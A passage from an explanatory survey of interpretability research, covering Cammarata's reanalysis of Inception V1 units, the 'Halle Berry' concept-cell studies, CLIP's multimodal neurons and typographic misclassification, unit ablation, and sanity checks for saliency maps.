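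Cammarata's main result is that 99 to 100% of the units in Inception V1's last layer were "easily interpretable" after retraining with a modified architecture. In the original studies, almost none were. The modifications were of a kind that designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, and Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same. The essay also reports that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly legible, though a small version might have one unit for cars in general where a large one has separate units for many kinds of car. Readers can browse the revised network much as they could Microscope.

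The essay also returns to the circuit that introduced superposition to readers in 2020. Cammarata writes that it was the only such circuit he and Olah published, that he never saw another, and that nobody else has published one as far as he knows. He objects that no later unit uses the combination. In terms of the toy network, nothing computes u₁ + u₂ − 1. If he is right, the original example lacked the one component that would have made it superposition.

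The fullest press account of the re-examination is *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, from the Chinese technology site Leiphone. It explains that the old optimization took shortcuts. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic images, and a search that reached dog images tended to stay there. Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints so that the search followed activations typical of real photographs. The team also looked at what suppresses a unit most strongly. Microscope's usual pictures don't show this, and neither does the unit's output, because any total below zero gives an activation of zero.

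These tools showed that the cat-and-car unit detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames, pointed car fronts and the spray from a fireboat all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The supposed dog units respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Cammarata's team traced gradients through this circuit and switched off parts of it. They found that the signal from a car feeds the units that classify dogs as well as those that classify cars.

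That finding means later car units do use the "dog" units, and the disagreement is about how. Under superposition, the car can be recovered only from the pattern across several units, and each unit's response to cars makes no sense alone. On Cammarata's account, each unit's response does make sense by itself (it signals "this thing faces forward"), and a car unit combines it with other clues.

Leiphone also describes an attempt to force superposition. Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no bypass, so all the information had to pass through those ten units. If networks combine unrelated features when they run short of space, this one should have done so. Instead, the ten units stayed readable and became broader, with one curve unit replacing ten curve detectors for different angles.

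This counts against superposition, although an early layer provides a fairly weak test. Sharing a unit does little harm when two features rarely occur together, as with cars and particular breeds of dog, but curves and circles occur together all the time. Shrinking a late layer in a similar way would be a stronger test, which the small versions of the whole network partly provide.

### Why units might seem mixed

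Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition. A unit first responds to one thing and, as training continues, begins responding to related things too. Leiphone gives the example of a unit that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and round things, then to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the unit polysemantic.

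This explanation could fit almost anything. Given four or five steps, a determined person can link any object to any other, and could link cats to cars without mentioning V shapes. The idea becomes testable if the steps have to appear in a certain order during training, so that the unit responds to yellow things before it responds to broccoli. Cammarata says that he has watched units grow during training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained the original Inception V1 design and followed the least legible units he could find, and these too had come to respond to related things. A stronger test would have people predict, from an earlier stage of training, what a unit will respond to next, and compare their success with guessing.

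### Who decided what counts as interpretable

The essay's opening summary gives the figure of 99 to 100% without naming a rater or a rubric. This weakens the claim, because legibility is a judgment, and a researcher who expects to find order may find it more easily than a stranger would. The essay discusses this problem more openly for language models, where Cammarata says that the share of units with one job depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as "one thing". The same problem arises with a V-shape detector, which has one job or several depending on whether the person judging it thinks in shapes or in objects.

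The before-and-after comparison also changes both the network and the tools. The low figure, which Leiphone puts at about 5%, comes from the original network and the old tools, while the high figure comes from a revised network and better tools. Leiphone reports that the better tools alone made many more of the original network's units interpretable, but doesn't say how many. Without that number, nobody can tell how much of the illegibility came from the network and how much from the visualizations. Legible units in the revised network are evidence about the effect of architecture, but they don't show that the original network's units, which Microscope catalogued, were legible all along.

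The essay quickly reached a large audience. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports praise from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and from an OpenAI researcher who called it a "major moment in scientific history". Leiphone ran a headline saying that AI is not a black box and that 99% of its neurons are clearly visible. The article applies that figure to the last layer of modern vision networks, and the essay's rough estimate for a language model is lower. The headline presented a result about one layer as a result about AI in general, much as Popular Science in 2015 had reported something visualization might do as something it had already done.

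Other researchers were less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, says Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds the objection that the work stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of units matter.

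These objections concern how far the essay's claims extend, and none disputes the V shapes or the retrained vision network. Hilton's objection is about coverage, since a network could have a million legible units and its behavior could still be mostly unexplained. Knowing what each unit responds to is only a first step toward knowing what the units do together. The detailed follow-up in November, including *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), examined language models.

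### Errors in both directions

If Cammarata is right about Inception V1, the pictures misled researchers in two opposite ways. Images full of dogs made them too confident that certain units were dog detectors, when the units responded to anything symmetrical that faced the camera. Images mixing whiskers with headlights made them too pessimistic about a unit with a simple function. The errors also compounded, because the car signal seemed hidden among unrelated units only to people who believed those units detected dogs.

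A complete catalogue prevents authors from showing only their best examples, but it doesn't protect against this kind of error. The same software generated the feature visualizations on every page, so a bias towards fur would affect all of them. Someone who opened twenty pages at random would have seen the bias on each one and might reasonably have mistaken it for a fact about the network.

The new reading could be wrong too. It also rests partly on synthetic images whose constraints somebody chose, and cat legs, which were on the original list, fit a V shape less obviously than a fox's face does. The flames and the fireboat are better evidence than the synthetic images, because they are not cats or cars and the 2020 account gives no reason for the unit to respond to them. They also conflict with the LessWrong explainer, which says only cats and cars excite units like this one.

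Inception V1's weights are public, so anyone can test whether unit 55 in layer 4e detects a V shape or detects cats and cars. If it detects a V shape, a plain drawing of a V should excite it, and a round-faced cat should excite it less than a narrow-faced one. If it detects cats and cars, the drawing should have very little effect, and the shape of the cat's face should make little difference.

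## Single-unit studies: the "Halle Berry" neuron and its counterpart in CLIP

Microscope showed the same few kinds of picture for every unit, whereas a single-unit study can include stimuli that should not excite the unit if its description is right. The most famous such study examined brain cells, and OpenAI's researchers borrowed its best-known example, the "Halle Berry" neuron, when they described CLIP in 2021.

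### Eight patients and 993 recordings

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where each patient's seizures began, and chose the locations only on medical grounds. Fine wires at the electrode tips picked up the firing of cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is critical for memory.

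Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers quickly worked out which pictures had made a cell fire, and soon showed the patient three to eight different views of each of those people or things. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each. The researchers counted a response only if the typical number of spikes (electrical pulses) after a picture was more than five standard deviations above the resting level and there were typically at least two spikes.

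Some recordings came from one cell, and others from a cluster of neighbors that the researchers couldn't separate.

| Recordings | Number |
|---|---|
| All (343 single cells, 650 clusters) | 993 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 |
| Responded consistently to different views of one person or thing | 51 |
| Responded to a person or thing and to its written name | 8 |

A single cell in one patient's right hippocampus fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for a drawing of her, for Berry in costume as Catwoman, and for the letters of her name. It did not fire for other drawings or for pictures of Catwoman that weren't of Berry, which rules out "drawings" and "Catwoman" as descriptions of what the cell responds to. In another patient, a cell fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston alone but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt.

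The researchers measured this consistency by calculating how reliably a cell's firing separated one person's pictures from all the others. A score of 1 means that every picture of Berry excited the cell more than any of the other pictures did, and 0.5 is what chance would give. The Berry cell scored 0.99. For each recording, the researchers also computed the score for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. In all 51 recordings in the table, the actual score was higher than all 99 random ones.

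One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a cluster of the patient's cells responded to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The cells seem to have responded to what the patient thought the picture showed, though the two buildings look somewhat alike.

### How many things does one cell respond to?

The experiment does not establish that the Berry cell responds only to Halle Berry, because the patient saw about a hundred pictures and an adult can recognize perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different things.

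Suppose a cell responds to a fraction *a* of the things its owner can recognize. If its responses to different things are independent, the chance that it ignores all of *n* further pictures is

(1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 0.54% and n = 93, this comes to about 60%. So most cells of this kind that responded to one picture in the first session would not respond to any of the other 93, and would seem to respond to only one thing. Yet a cell that responds to 0.54% of 10,000 to 30,000 things would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

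Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues derived the 0.54% figure in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* from 1,425 recordings made over 34 sessions. They started by treating every value of *a* as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to find which values best fitted the number of pictures that had produced responses. The estimate rises to 1.2% with a looser definition of a response, and to 0.9% if half of the silent cells are left out. The true fraction could also be lower, because the wires tend to miss cells that never fire and the patients saw mostly familiar people and places.

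Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already written that they did not mean to imply one cell for one person. Eight of their 51 consistent recordings showed responses to two people, or to a person and an object. They also thought that finding any such cells in so little time suggested that each person had more than one. If each person or thing had exactly one cell among the region's roughly one billion, 993 recordings with 94 pictures per session would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a match. In Quanta Magazine's *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories* (2025), Quian Quiroga said that with such luck he should have given up science for gambling.

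Later studies found many of the extra responses this reasoning predicts. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (2016), De Falco, Ison and colleagues analyzed 261 recordings of cells that responded to more than one picture. The cells responded to three pictures on average, usually of people or places with some connection, such as Superman and Mr. Incredible. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (2020), Rey, Gori and colleagues showed each stimulus 30 times instead of six, and found that 7 of 35 responsive cells fired for more than one person. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026), Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that a cell that fired for Jennifer Aniston also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

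The pictures a cell responds to can also depend on the task. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) asked patients to compare pictures. In 33 of 61 cells, a picture that otherwise produced no response did produce one when the patient had to compare it with the cell's preferred picture. Showing pictures one at a time would not have revealed this effect, however many were used.

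There is also a dispute about whether some of these cells respond to concepts at all. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (2025) questions the standard view that the cells ignore visual features. In recordings from 3,581 cells in 19 patients, Cao, Wang and colleagues found some that responded to groups of faces with similar features, regardless of whose faces they were, and could predict these cells' responses to new faces. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the patients saw each picture only once and that the study used a weak threshold, so many of the responses could be false positives. They add that the cells responded too late for ordinary visual processing. Quian Quiroga has an obvious stake in the answer, but the objection about repetition seems fair. However, the successful predictions for new faces are harder to explain as noise.

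### "A Halle Berry cell or two"

The public heard a simpler story. *Single-Cell Recognition* (2005), a Caltech press release, announced that a single neuron can recognize people, landmarks and objects. In *A Neuron With Halle Berry's Name on It*, Blakeslee (2005) told New York Times readers that a fan of the actress has "a Halle Berry cell or two", meaning one cell or "a small handful". But Waydo and colleagues estimated that a typical picture activates about five million cells in this region.

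Scientific American titled the researchers' own popular article *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, although in it they argue the opposite, that finding one Aniston cell suggests there are more. *The Value of Failure in Science* says popular science revived the old idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother, even though Quian Quiroga explicitly rejected it.

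### The Spider-Man unit

OpenAI trained CLIP's two networks, one for images and one for text, to match pictures from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* focuses on the last convolutional layer of the image network. For each unit, Goh and colleagues looked at feature visualizations, dataset examples, and the English words that activated it most when shown as images of text. In a sample of 50 units, they judged 76% (±12 percentage points) to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic but with interpretable parts. They could not yet interpret the remaining 6%.

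Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man unit, number 244, while looking through dataset examples. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of the character, spider-themed icons, and the written word "spider". The paper contrasts it with a person detector from Inception V1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

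A unit like this is hard to show in one synthetic image, because activation maximization may mix a mask, a spider and some lettering into nonsense, or show only one of them. The team therefore made a separate image for each type of content, such as faces, text, logos or architecture. To make a face image, they collected pictures of faces and trained a simple classifier to tell them from ordinary pictures, using the activations of an earlier layer. They then searched for the image *x* that maximizes

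f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of earlier activations, f(g(x)) is the unit's activation, *w* is the list of the classifier's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is ordinary activation maximization. The second rewards face-like content, but only where it excites the unit, because the gradient ∇f is zero for earlier activations that have no effect on the unit. For example, if two earlier activations both indicate faces but the unit's slopes for them are 2 and 0, only the first activation is rewarded.

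This is a sensible way to separate the parts of a unit's response. But the researchers chose the themes, so a face in the face image doesn't show that faces make up much of what the unit normally responds to.

### Labeling the whole range

The team gave examples for the Spider-Man unit but tested a few other units more thoroughly. The best example is a unit for Donald Trump. The researchers divided its activation range, from strongest inhibition to strongest excitation, into equal steps and collected the same number of images at each step, about 650 in all. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit.

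More than 90% of the images that activated the unit above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Weaker activations included people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The team also measured the unit's total before the network replaces negative values with zero. Rainbow flags and Martin Luther King Jr. pushed this total well below zero. Only four images in the original sample related to black or gay rights, so the researchers took the top ten search results for each of those terms without checking their activations first. These images also pushed the total below zero.

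The method addresses much of the concern that an image that maximally activates a unit doesn't show the unit's ordinary behavior. It also reduces wishful labeling. The labeler knew what the team expected the unit to detect but couldn't see the activations, and so couldn't easily favor high-activation images when assigning the "Trump" label.

The plots can't show how many pictures of Trump the unit misses. If it responded strongly to only 200 out of 1,000 such pictures, the images at the top of the range could still be more than 90% Trump, while the other 800 would be hidden among the millions of unrelated images near zero. Goh and colleagues make this point, and as a partial check they searched for photographs of named people giving speeches and compared the unit's typical response to each person.

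### How far the analogy goes

Nick Cammarata, who later wrote the Inception V1 essay described in the previous section, drew the connection to the brain study, and it became the frame for the whole paper. In its announcement, OpenAI said that the Spider-Man unit bore "a remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron and suggested that abstraction may be a mechanism common to artificial and natural vision.

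"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports that CLIP has no dedicated unit for the vast majority of people it recognizes, and represents them with combinations of units. Trump was the only person with a unit in every CLIP model the researchers examined. The paper rejects the comparison with grandmother cells because the units also respond to related things, and warns that even the milder term "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into them. It instead compares the units to the topics that language models learn from text.

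CLIP's training offers a fairly ordinary explanation for such units. A photograph of Spider-Man, a comic-book drawing of him and an image of his name are likely to have similar captions, so treating them alike helps the network match images with captions. The paper makes roughly this argument and says the units may seem natural in retrospect. This explanation weakens the case for a common mechanism, since two systems can respond to the same things for quite different reasons.

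The analogy is weakest on memory. The paper opens with a remark by Quian Quiroga about the transformation of visual shapes into "conceptual information". He originally said "conceptual memory-related information", but the part about memory was cut as less relevant, according to a note in the paper. Memory is central for neuroscientists. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe cells in the medial temporal lobe that fire for one person or thing and, within hours, begin to fire for a second that the patient has learned to associate with the first. CLIP's weights stay fixed after training, so the Spider-Man unit can't change in this way.

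The Decoder put the parallel with people in its headline, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. The article itself was more accurate, saying that the significance of the 2005 work was still controversial and that the idea of a grandmother neuron was outdated. A reader who saw only the headline could mistake a result about CLIP for one about human brains, or expect to find one unit per celebrity. OpenAI's own announcement had already encouraged the first misreading.

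### Writing "trash" on a photograph

The strongest evidence in the CLIP work came from changing the network's input. If the units that help CLIP recognize objects also respond to written words, writing the wrong word on an object should change how CLIP classifies it. The researchers tested this by putting incorrect handwritten paper labels on household items, and CLIP often misclassified the items as a result.

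"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" measured how often printed words could make CLIP mislabel a photograph. The researchers printed a word at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7 to 8% of the pixels. They counted a success when the intended wrong label became CLIP's first choice, and left out photographs that already had that label. One photograph of a chihuahua, labeled correctly before, became "pizza" with 83.7% confidence.

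| Text added | Intended wrong label | Success rate | How the team found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% | Looking through units |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% | Trying out class names |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% | Looking through units |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% | Looking through units |

The researchers had to say beforehand which label would appear, and if CLIP had ignored the writing, the success rates would have been close to zero. They used ordinary photographs that they had not selected for exciting any unit, and they measured the change in CLIP's output, so nobody had to judge whether an image looked like a piggy bank. A picture made by activation maximization can hardly be wrong in this way, because somebody can find a description for whatever it shows and no measurement contradicts the description.

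The dollar signs are particularly good evidence because they are not the name of the class. The team chose them after noticing that a unit responding to piggy banks also responds to "$" and words such as "cheap". Someone who knew only that CLIP could read might have tried "piggy bank", but would have had less reason to try dollar signs.

Even so, the idea did not come only from looking at units. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify images. The attacks don't prove that any particular unit is responsible, since the dollar signs could produce the "piggy bank" label through many other units at once. To test this, researchers would have to switch off the piggy-bank unit and repeat the attack. If that unit causes most of the effect,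 the 36.4% should fall sharply.

The team made one direct test of single units, on words for emotions. They used the network's weights to work out which image unit contributed most to a sentence such as "I feel jealous". They then gave CLIP a blank image, artificially raised that unit's activation, and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word went up. This shows that the unit *can* affect the output, but not how much CLIP relies on it when it processes a real photograph.

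### Switching off selective units

It is tempting to assume that a unit with a clear preference must be important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this three years before the CLIP paper, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They used three classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. For each unit they calculated

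selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favorite class and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds to dogs alone scores 1, and one with no preference scores 0.

They then compared these scores with the damage from switching off each unit. In the ImageNet network, as in the two smaller networks discussed in the first section, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. The researchers repeated the analysis with a measure that credits units for carrying information about several classes, and again found no useful relationship. They warned that studying selective units, or finding the inputs that excite them most, may be misleading.

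One objection is that overall performance can hide serious damage to a single class, as in the earlier ski-resort example. Redundancy is a more serious problem. Suppose two units each add 2 to the score for "beagle", and the network chooses that label whenever the score is above 1. Removing either unit leaves a score of 2, so the label stays the same, but removing both leaves 0 and the network no longer recognizes the beagle. Each unit therefore looks useless when removed alone, even though the network needs at least one of them. This seems to happen in practice. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that removing two units together often does more damage than the two separate removals added together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that removed units cumulatively and even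 found signs that selectivity helps.

Leavitt and Morcos also pointed out that a network is trained with all its units present. Removing one afterwards shows how the loss affects that network, but not whether a network needs selective units to learn the task. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and tested how well they performed. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing selective units does more harm early in training than later, so a unit that seems dispensable in the finished network may have been important while the network was learning.

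The 2018 result also doesn't transfer directly to CLIP. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective units were for the classes their networks had to output, and said they had not tested units selective for other features. Spider-Man, for example, is not an ImageNet class. The experiment does show that a selective unit isn't necessarily important, so each unit needs its own test.

Later researchers ran such tests on similar units. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that some units in a language model trained only on text respond to particular image content. Changing these units' activations could remove the corresponding concept from the model's captions.

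## Saliency maps and the experiments with random weights and labels

Switching off a unit shows how much a network's labels depend on that unit. But when a network mistakes a beagle for a fox, its user usually wants to know which parts of that photograph led to the mistake. Saliency maps are supposed to help with this. By 2018 researchers had invented more than a dozen ways of making them, and different methods often produced quite different maps from the same photograph and network.

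### How the main methods work

All of these methods start from S, the network's score for one class. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels *x*:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A color photograph has three slopes per pixel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the original method shades each pixel by the largest of the three, ignoring signs. The resulting maps tend to look speckled and diffuse.

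Gradient maps can also miss important parts of an image when the score saturates. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness of a patch rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 however bright the patch gets. At a brightness of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient map gives the patch no importance, even though turning the patch black would reduce the score to 0.

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slopes along a straight path from a baseline x̄, usually a black image, to the photograph:

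E(x) = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. The patch therefore gets a value of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is how much it raised the score. The values in an integrated-gradients map add up to the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for the baseline. Wang and colleagues list this property, called completeness, among several axioms that researchers use to choose between methods, since nobody has a correct map to compare them with.

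Gradient times input simply multiplies each pixel by its slope:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

Adebayo and colleagues describe multiplying the gradient by the input as another remedy for saturation and diffuse maps. It makes the map less diffuse, since a black pixel (x = 0) always gets a value of zero. But it doesn't fix the saturated patch above, where the gradient is zero, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

SmoothGrad tries to remove the speckle by adding random noise to the photograph *N* times and averaging the maps:

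E_smooth(x) = (1/N) · Σ E(x + noise)

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For each channel A_k, it averages the slopes of the class score over all positions to get a weight α_k, then adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

E(x) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k)

If a channel for floppy ears has a weight of 2 and a channel for grass has a weight of −1, the map is bright where there are ears and dark where there is only grass. The layer's grid is much coarser than the photograph, so the map shows a soft blob over a region.

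Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation for a practical reason. They had built networks without max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in each small neighborhood, and according to Wang and colleagues an earlier visualization method did not work well without it. Ordinary backpropagation passes a slope back through a unit if the unit is active and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative slope:

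R_below = R_above if a > 0 and R_above > 0, otherwise 0

Here *a* is the unit's activation, R_above is the signal arriving from the output side, and R_below is the signal continuing towards the pixels. Suppose two active units affect the beagle score, one for ears with a slope of 2 and one for whiskers with a slope of −3. Ordinary backpropagation sends both numbers back, but guided backpropagation sends only the 2. The evidence against "beagle" therefore disappears, and the result is no longer the gradient of the score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map to add fine detail to the Grad-CAM blob.

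Adebayo and colleagues observed that visual appeal had often guided the development of these methods. Integrated gradients is a partial exception, because its axioms don't concern how a map looks. But removing speckle and adding fine detail improve a map's appearance. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that guided backpropagation makes more attractive maps than the plain gradient, but that these maps aren't better in any clear sense.

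### Randomizing the weights

If a saliency map looks the same after random numbers have replaced a network's weights, it can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test and ran it on several networks:

- Inception v3, a later relative of Inception V1, trained on ImageNet. The correct label was among its top five for 93.9% of test photographs.
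- A small convolutional network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (99.2% accuracy), and a version for Fashion MNIST, a set of the same format showing clothes.
- A network without convolutions for each of the same two datasets (98.7% accuracy on the digits).
- Inception v4, trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones.

The main version of the test starts at the output and works down:

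1. Make a saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights nearest the output with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomize the next block of layers as well, make another map, and continue down to the first layer. Inception v3 took 17 stages, and after the last one none of its trained weights remained.
4. Compare each map with the original.

In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as they were.

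The researchers compared maps in four ways. The first two used the Spearman rank correlation, once with the signs of the values and once without. This correlation is 1 when two maps rank the pixels' importance in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares averages, contrast and pattern in small patches. The fourth compared the directions of edges in each area. To calibrate these measures, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

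The gradient map changed when the weights did, and the researchers counted both it and Grad-CAM as passing. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same at every stage, on every network and dataset, and whichever single layer the researchers randomized. On the X-ray network, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained weights and for completely random ones, so a doctor could not have told from the second map that the network had learned nothing about bones.

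Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed, so by this measure its maps also stayed similar. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are smooth, and two smooth maps can have a similar structure even when their blobs differ somewhat.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The two measures of structure stayed high, as did the rank correlation between the original and new maps when signs were ignored. But when signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomization began.

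### Same pixels, scrambled signs

A network with four input pixels and no hidden layers shows how a saliency map can lose its content but still look the same. The network's score is the sum of each pixel times its weight, so the gradient is the list of weights.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Trained weights | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Random weights | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
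| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 5 | −8 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | −10 | 4 |

The other two pixels are black in the input, so both maps leave them dark and light up only pixels 3 and 4. In a display that shows only the size of each value, the maps look much alike, and their rank correlation without signs is 0.78. With signs, the correlation is −1, because pixel 3 raises the score and pixel 4 lowers it in the trained network, while the reverse is true in the random network.

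The signs happen to be exactly reversed here. With thousands of pixels and random weights, about half of the signs would match by chance, so the correlation would be near zero, as Adebayo and colleagues found. The effect is strongest on mostly black images such as MNIST digits. The gradient map doesn't have this problem, because it shows the weights themselves, including those for black pixels.

Integrated gradients gives the same two maps here if the baseline is black. For any linear network, the slope is the same all along the path, so the map is (x − x̄) ⊙ w, where *w* is the list of weights. The formula in the paper by Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly includes an extra factor of one half. The trained network's score is 5 − 8 = −3, and the values in its map add up to −3, as completeness requires. With the extra factor, they would add up to −1.5. The mistake doesn't affect the argument,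 since halving every value leaves the pattern unchanged.

### Shuffling the labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing datasets, so that one picture of a 0 might be labeled 7 and another 3. They trained networks on the shuffled data until they reached more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures. A network can only do this by memorizing individual pictures, and on new pictures these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

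This test is closer to a fault that could happen in practice, such as a hospital's software attaching diagnoses to the wrong scans. A network trained on those scans would have structured weights, but none of that structure would concern how a scan relates to its diagnosis. A map that looked the same for this network and for a properly trained one couldn't explain anything about that relationship.

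The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The highlighted areas in Grad-CAM's map became more broken up. Guided backpropagation's map changed visibly this time, but it still gave positive importance to most of the digit, which would look quite plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels were random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again showed a clear digit, but many of the values had changed sign.

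The original paper claimed that some saliency methods fail these tests, and it describes itself as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". People often summarize the experiments more broadly, as showing that saliency maps don't depend on the network. For example, *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) says that the original paper finds most gradient-based methods "invariant to parameter and data randomization" and claims that such methods are inadequate for explaining models. The plain gradient, the simplest and oldest of these methods, passed both tests, though gradient maps can still mislead because the tests are only sanity checks.

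### Why the maps look like edges

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector is not trained and uses no classifier, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants.

To explain the resemblance, they analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides one 3-by-3 filter with random weights over a gray image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. The slope for the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is

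∂S/∂x_ij = Σ a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl

where *k* and *l* each run from −1 to 1, w_kl is a filter weight, and *a* is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 where it is not. (Strictly, the order of the weights depends on how one writes the convolution, but this makes no difference to the argument.) The slope at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine units around it are on.

The example below uses a single row of pixels, which is dark on the left and bright on the right and continues unchanged at both ends. The filter has three weights, for the pixel to the left, the pixel itself and the pixel to the right.

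| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient with filter (−3, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with filter (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a uniform stretch, the first filter gives −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 times the brightness, so every unit is off and the slope is zero. At the edge, the units at pixels 4 and 5 turn on (their results are 3 and 7), which changes the slope at those pixels and the ones next to them. With the second filter, every unit is on except the one at pixel 4. The slopes are different but are also constant except near the edge. Any filter that reacts to the edge will mark it in the map, even if the network has learned nothing.

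A photograph's edges mostly follow the outlines of objects, so a map of edges will often surround the right object. Adebayo and colleagues warned about confirmation bias in interpreting such maps. Someone who expects the network to have used the bird will see the bird's outline in the map and conclude that the network did use it.

The one-layer analysis can't fully explain the results, though. The plain gradient also marks edges in the small network, but in the deep networks it passed the tests and guided backpropagation failed them. Adebayo and colleagues suggested only that a similar principle might apply to many layers. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* argues mathematically that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

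### Is multiplying by the input a fault?

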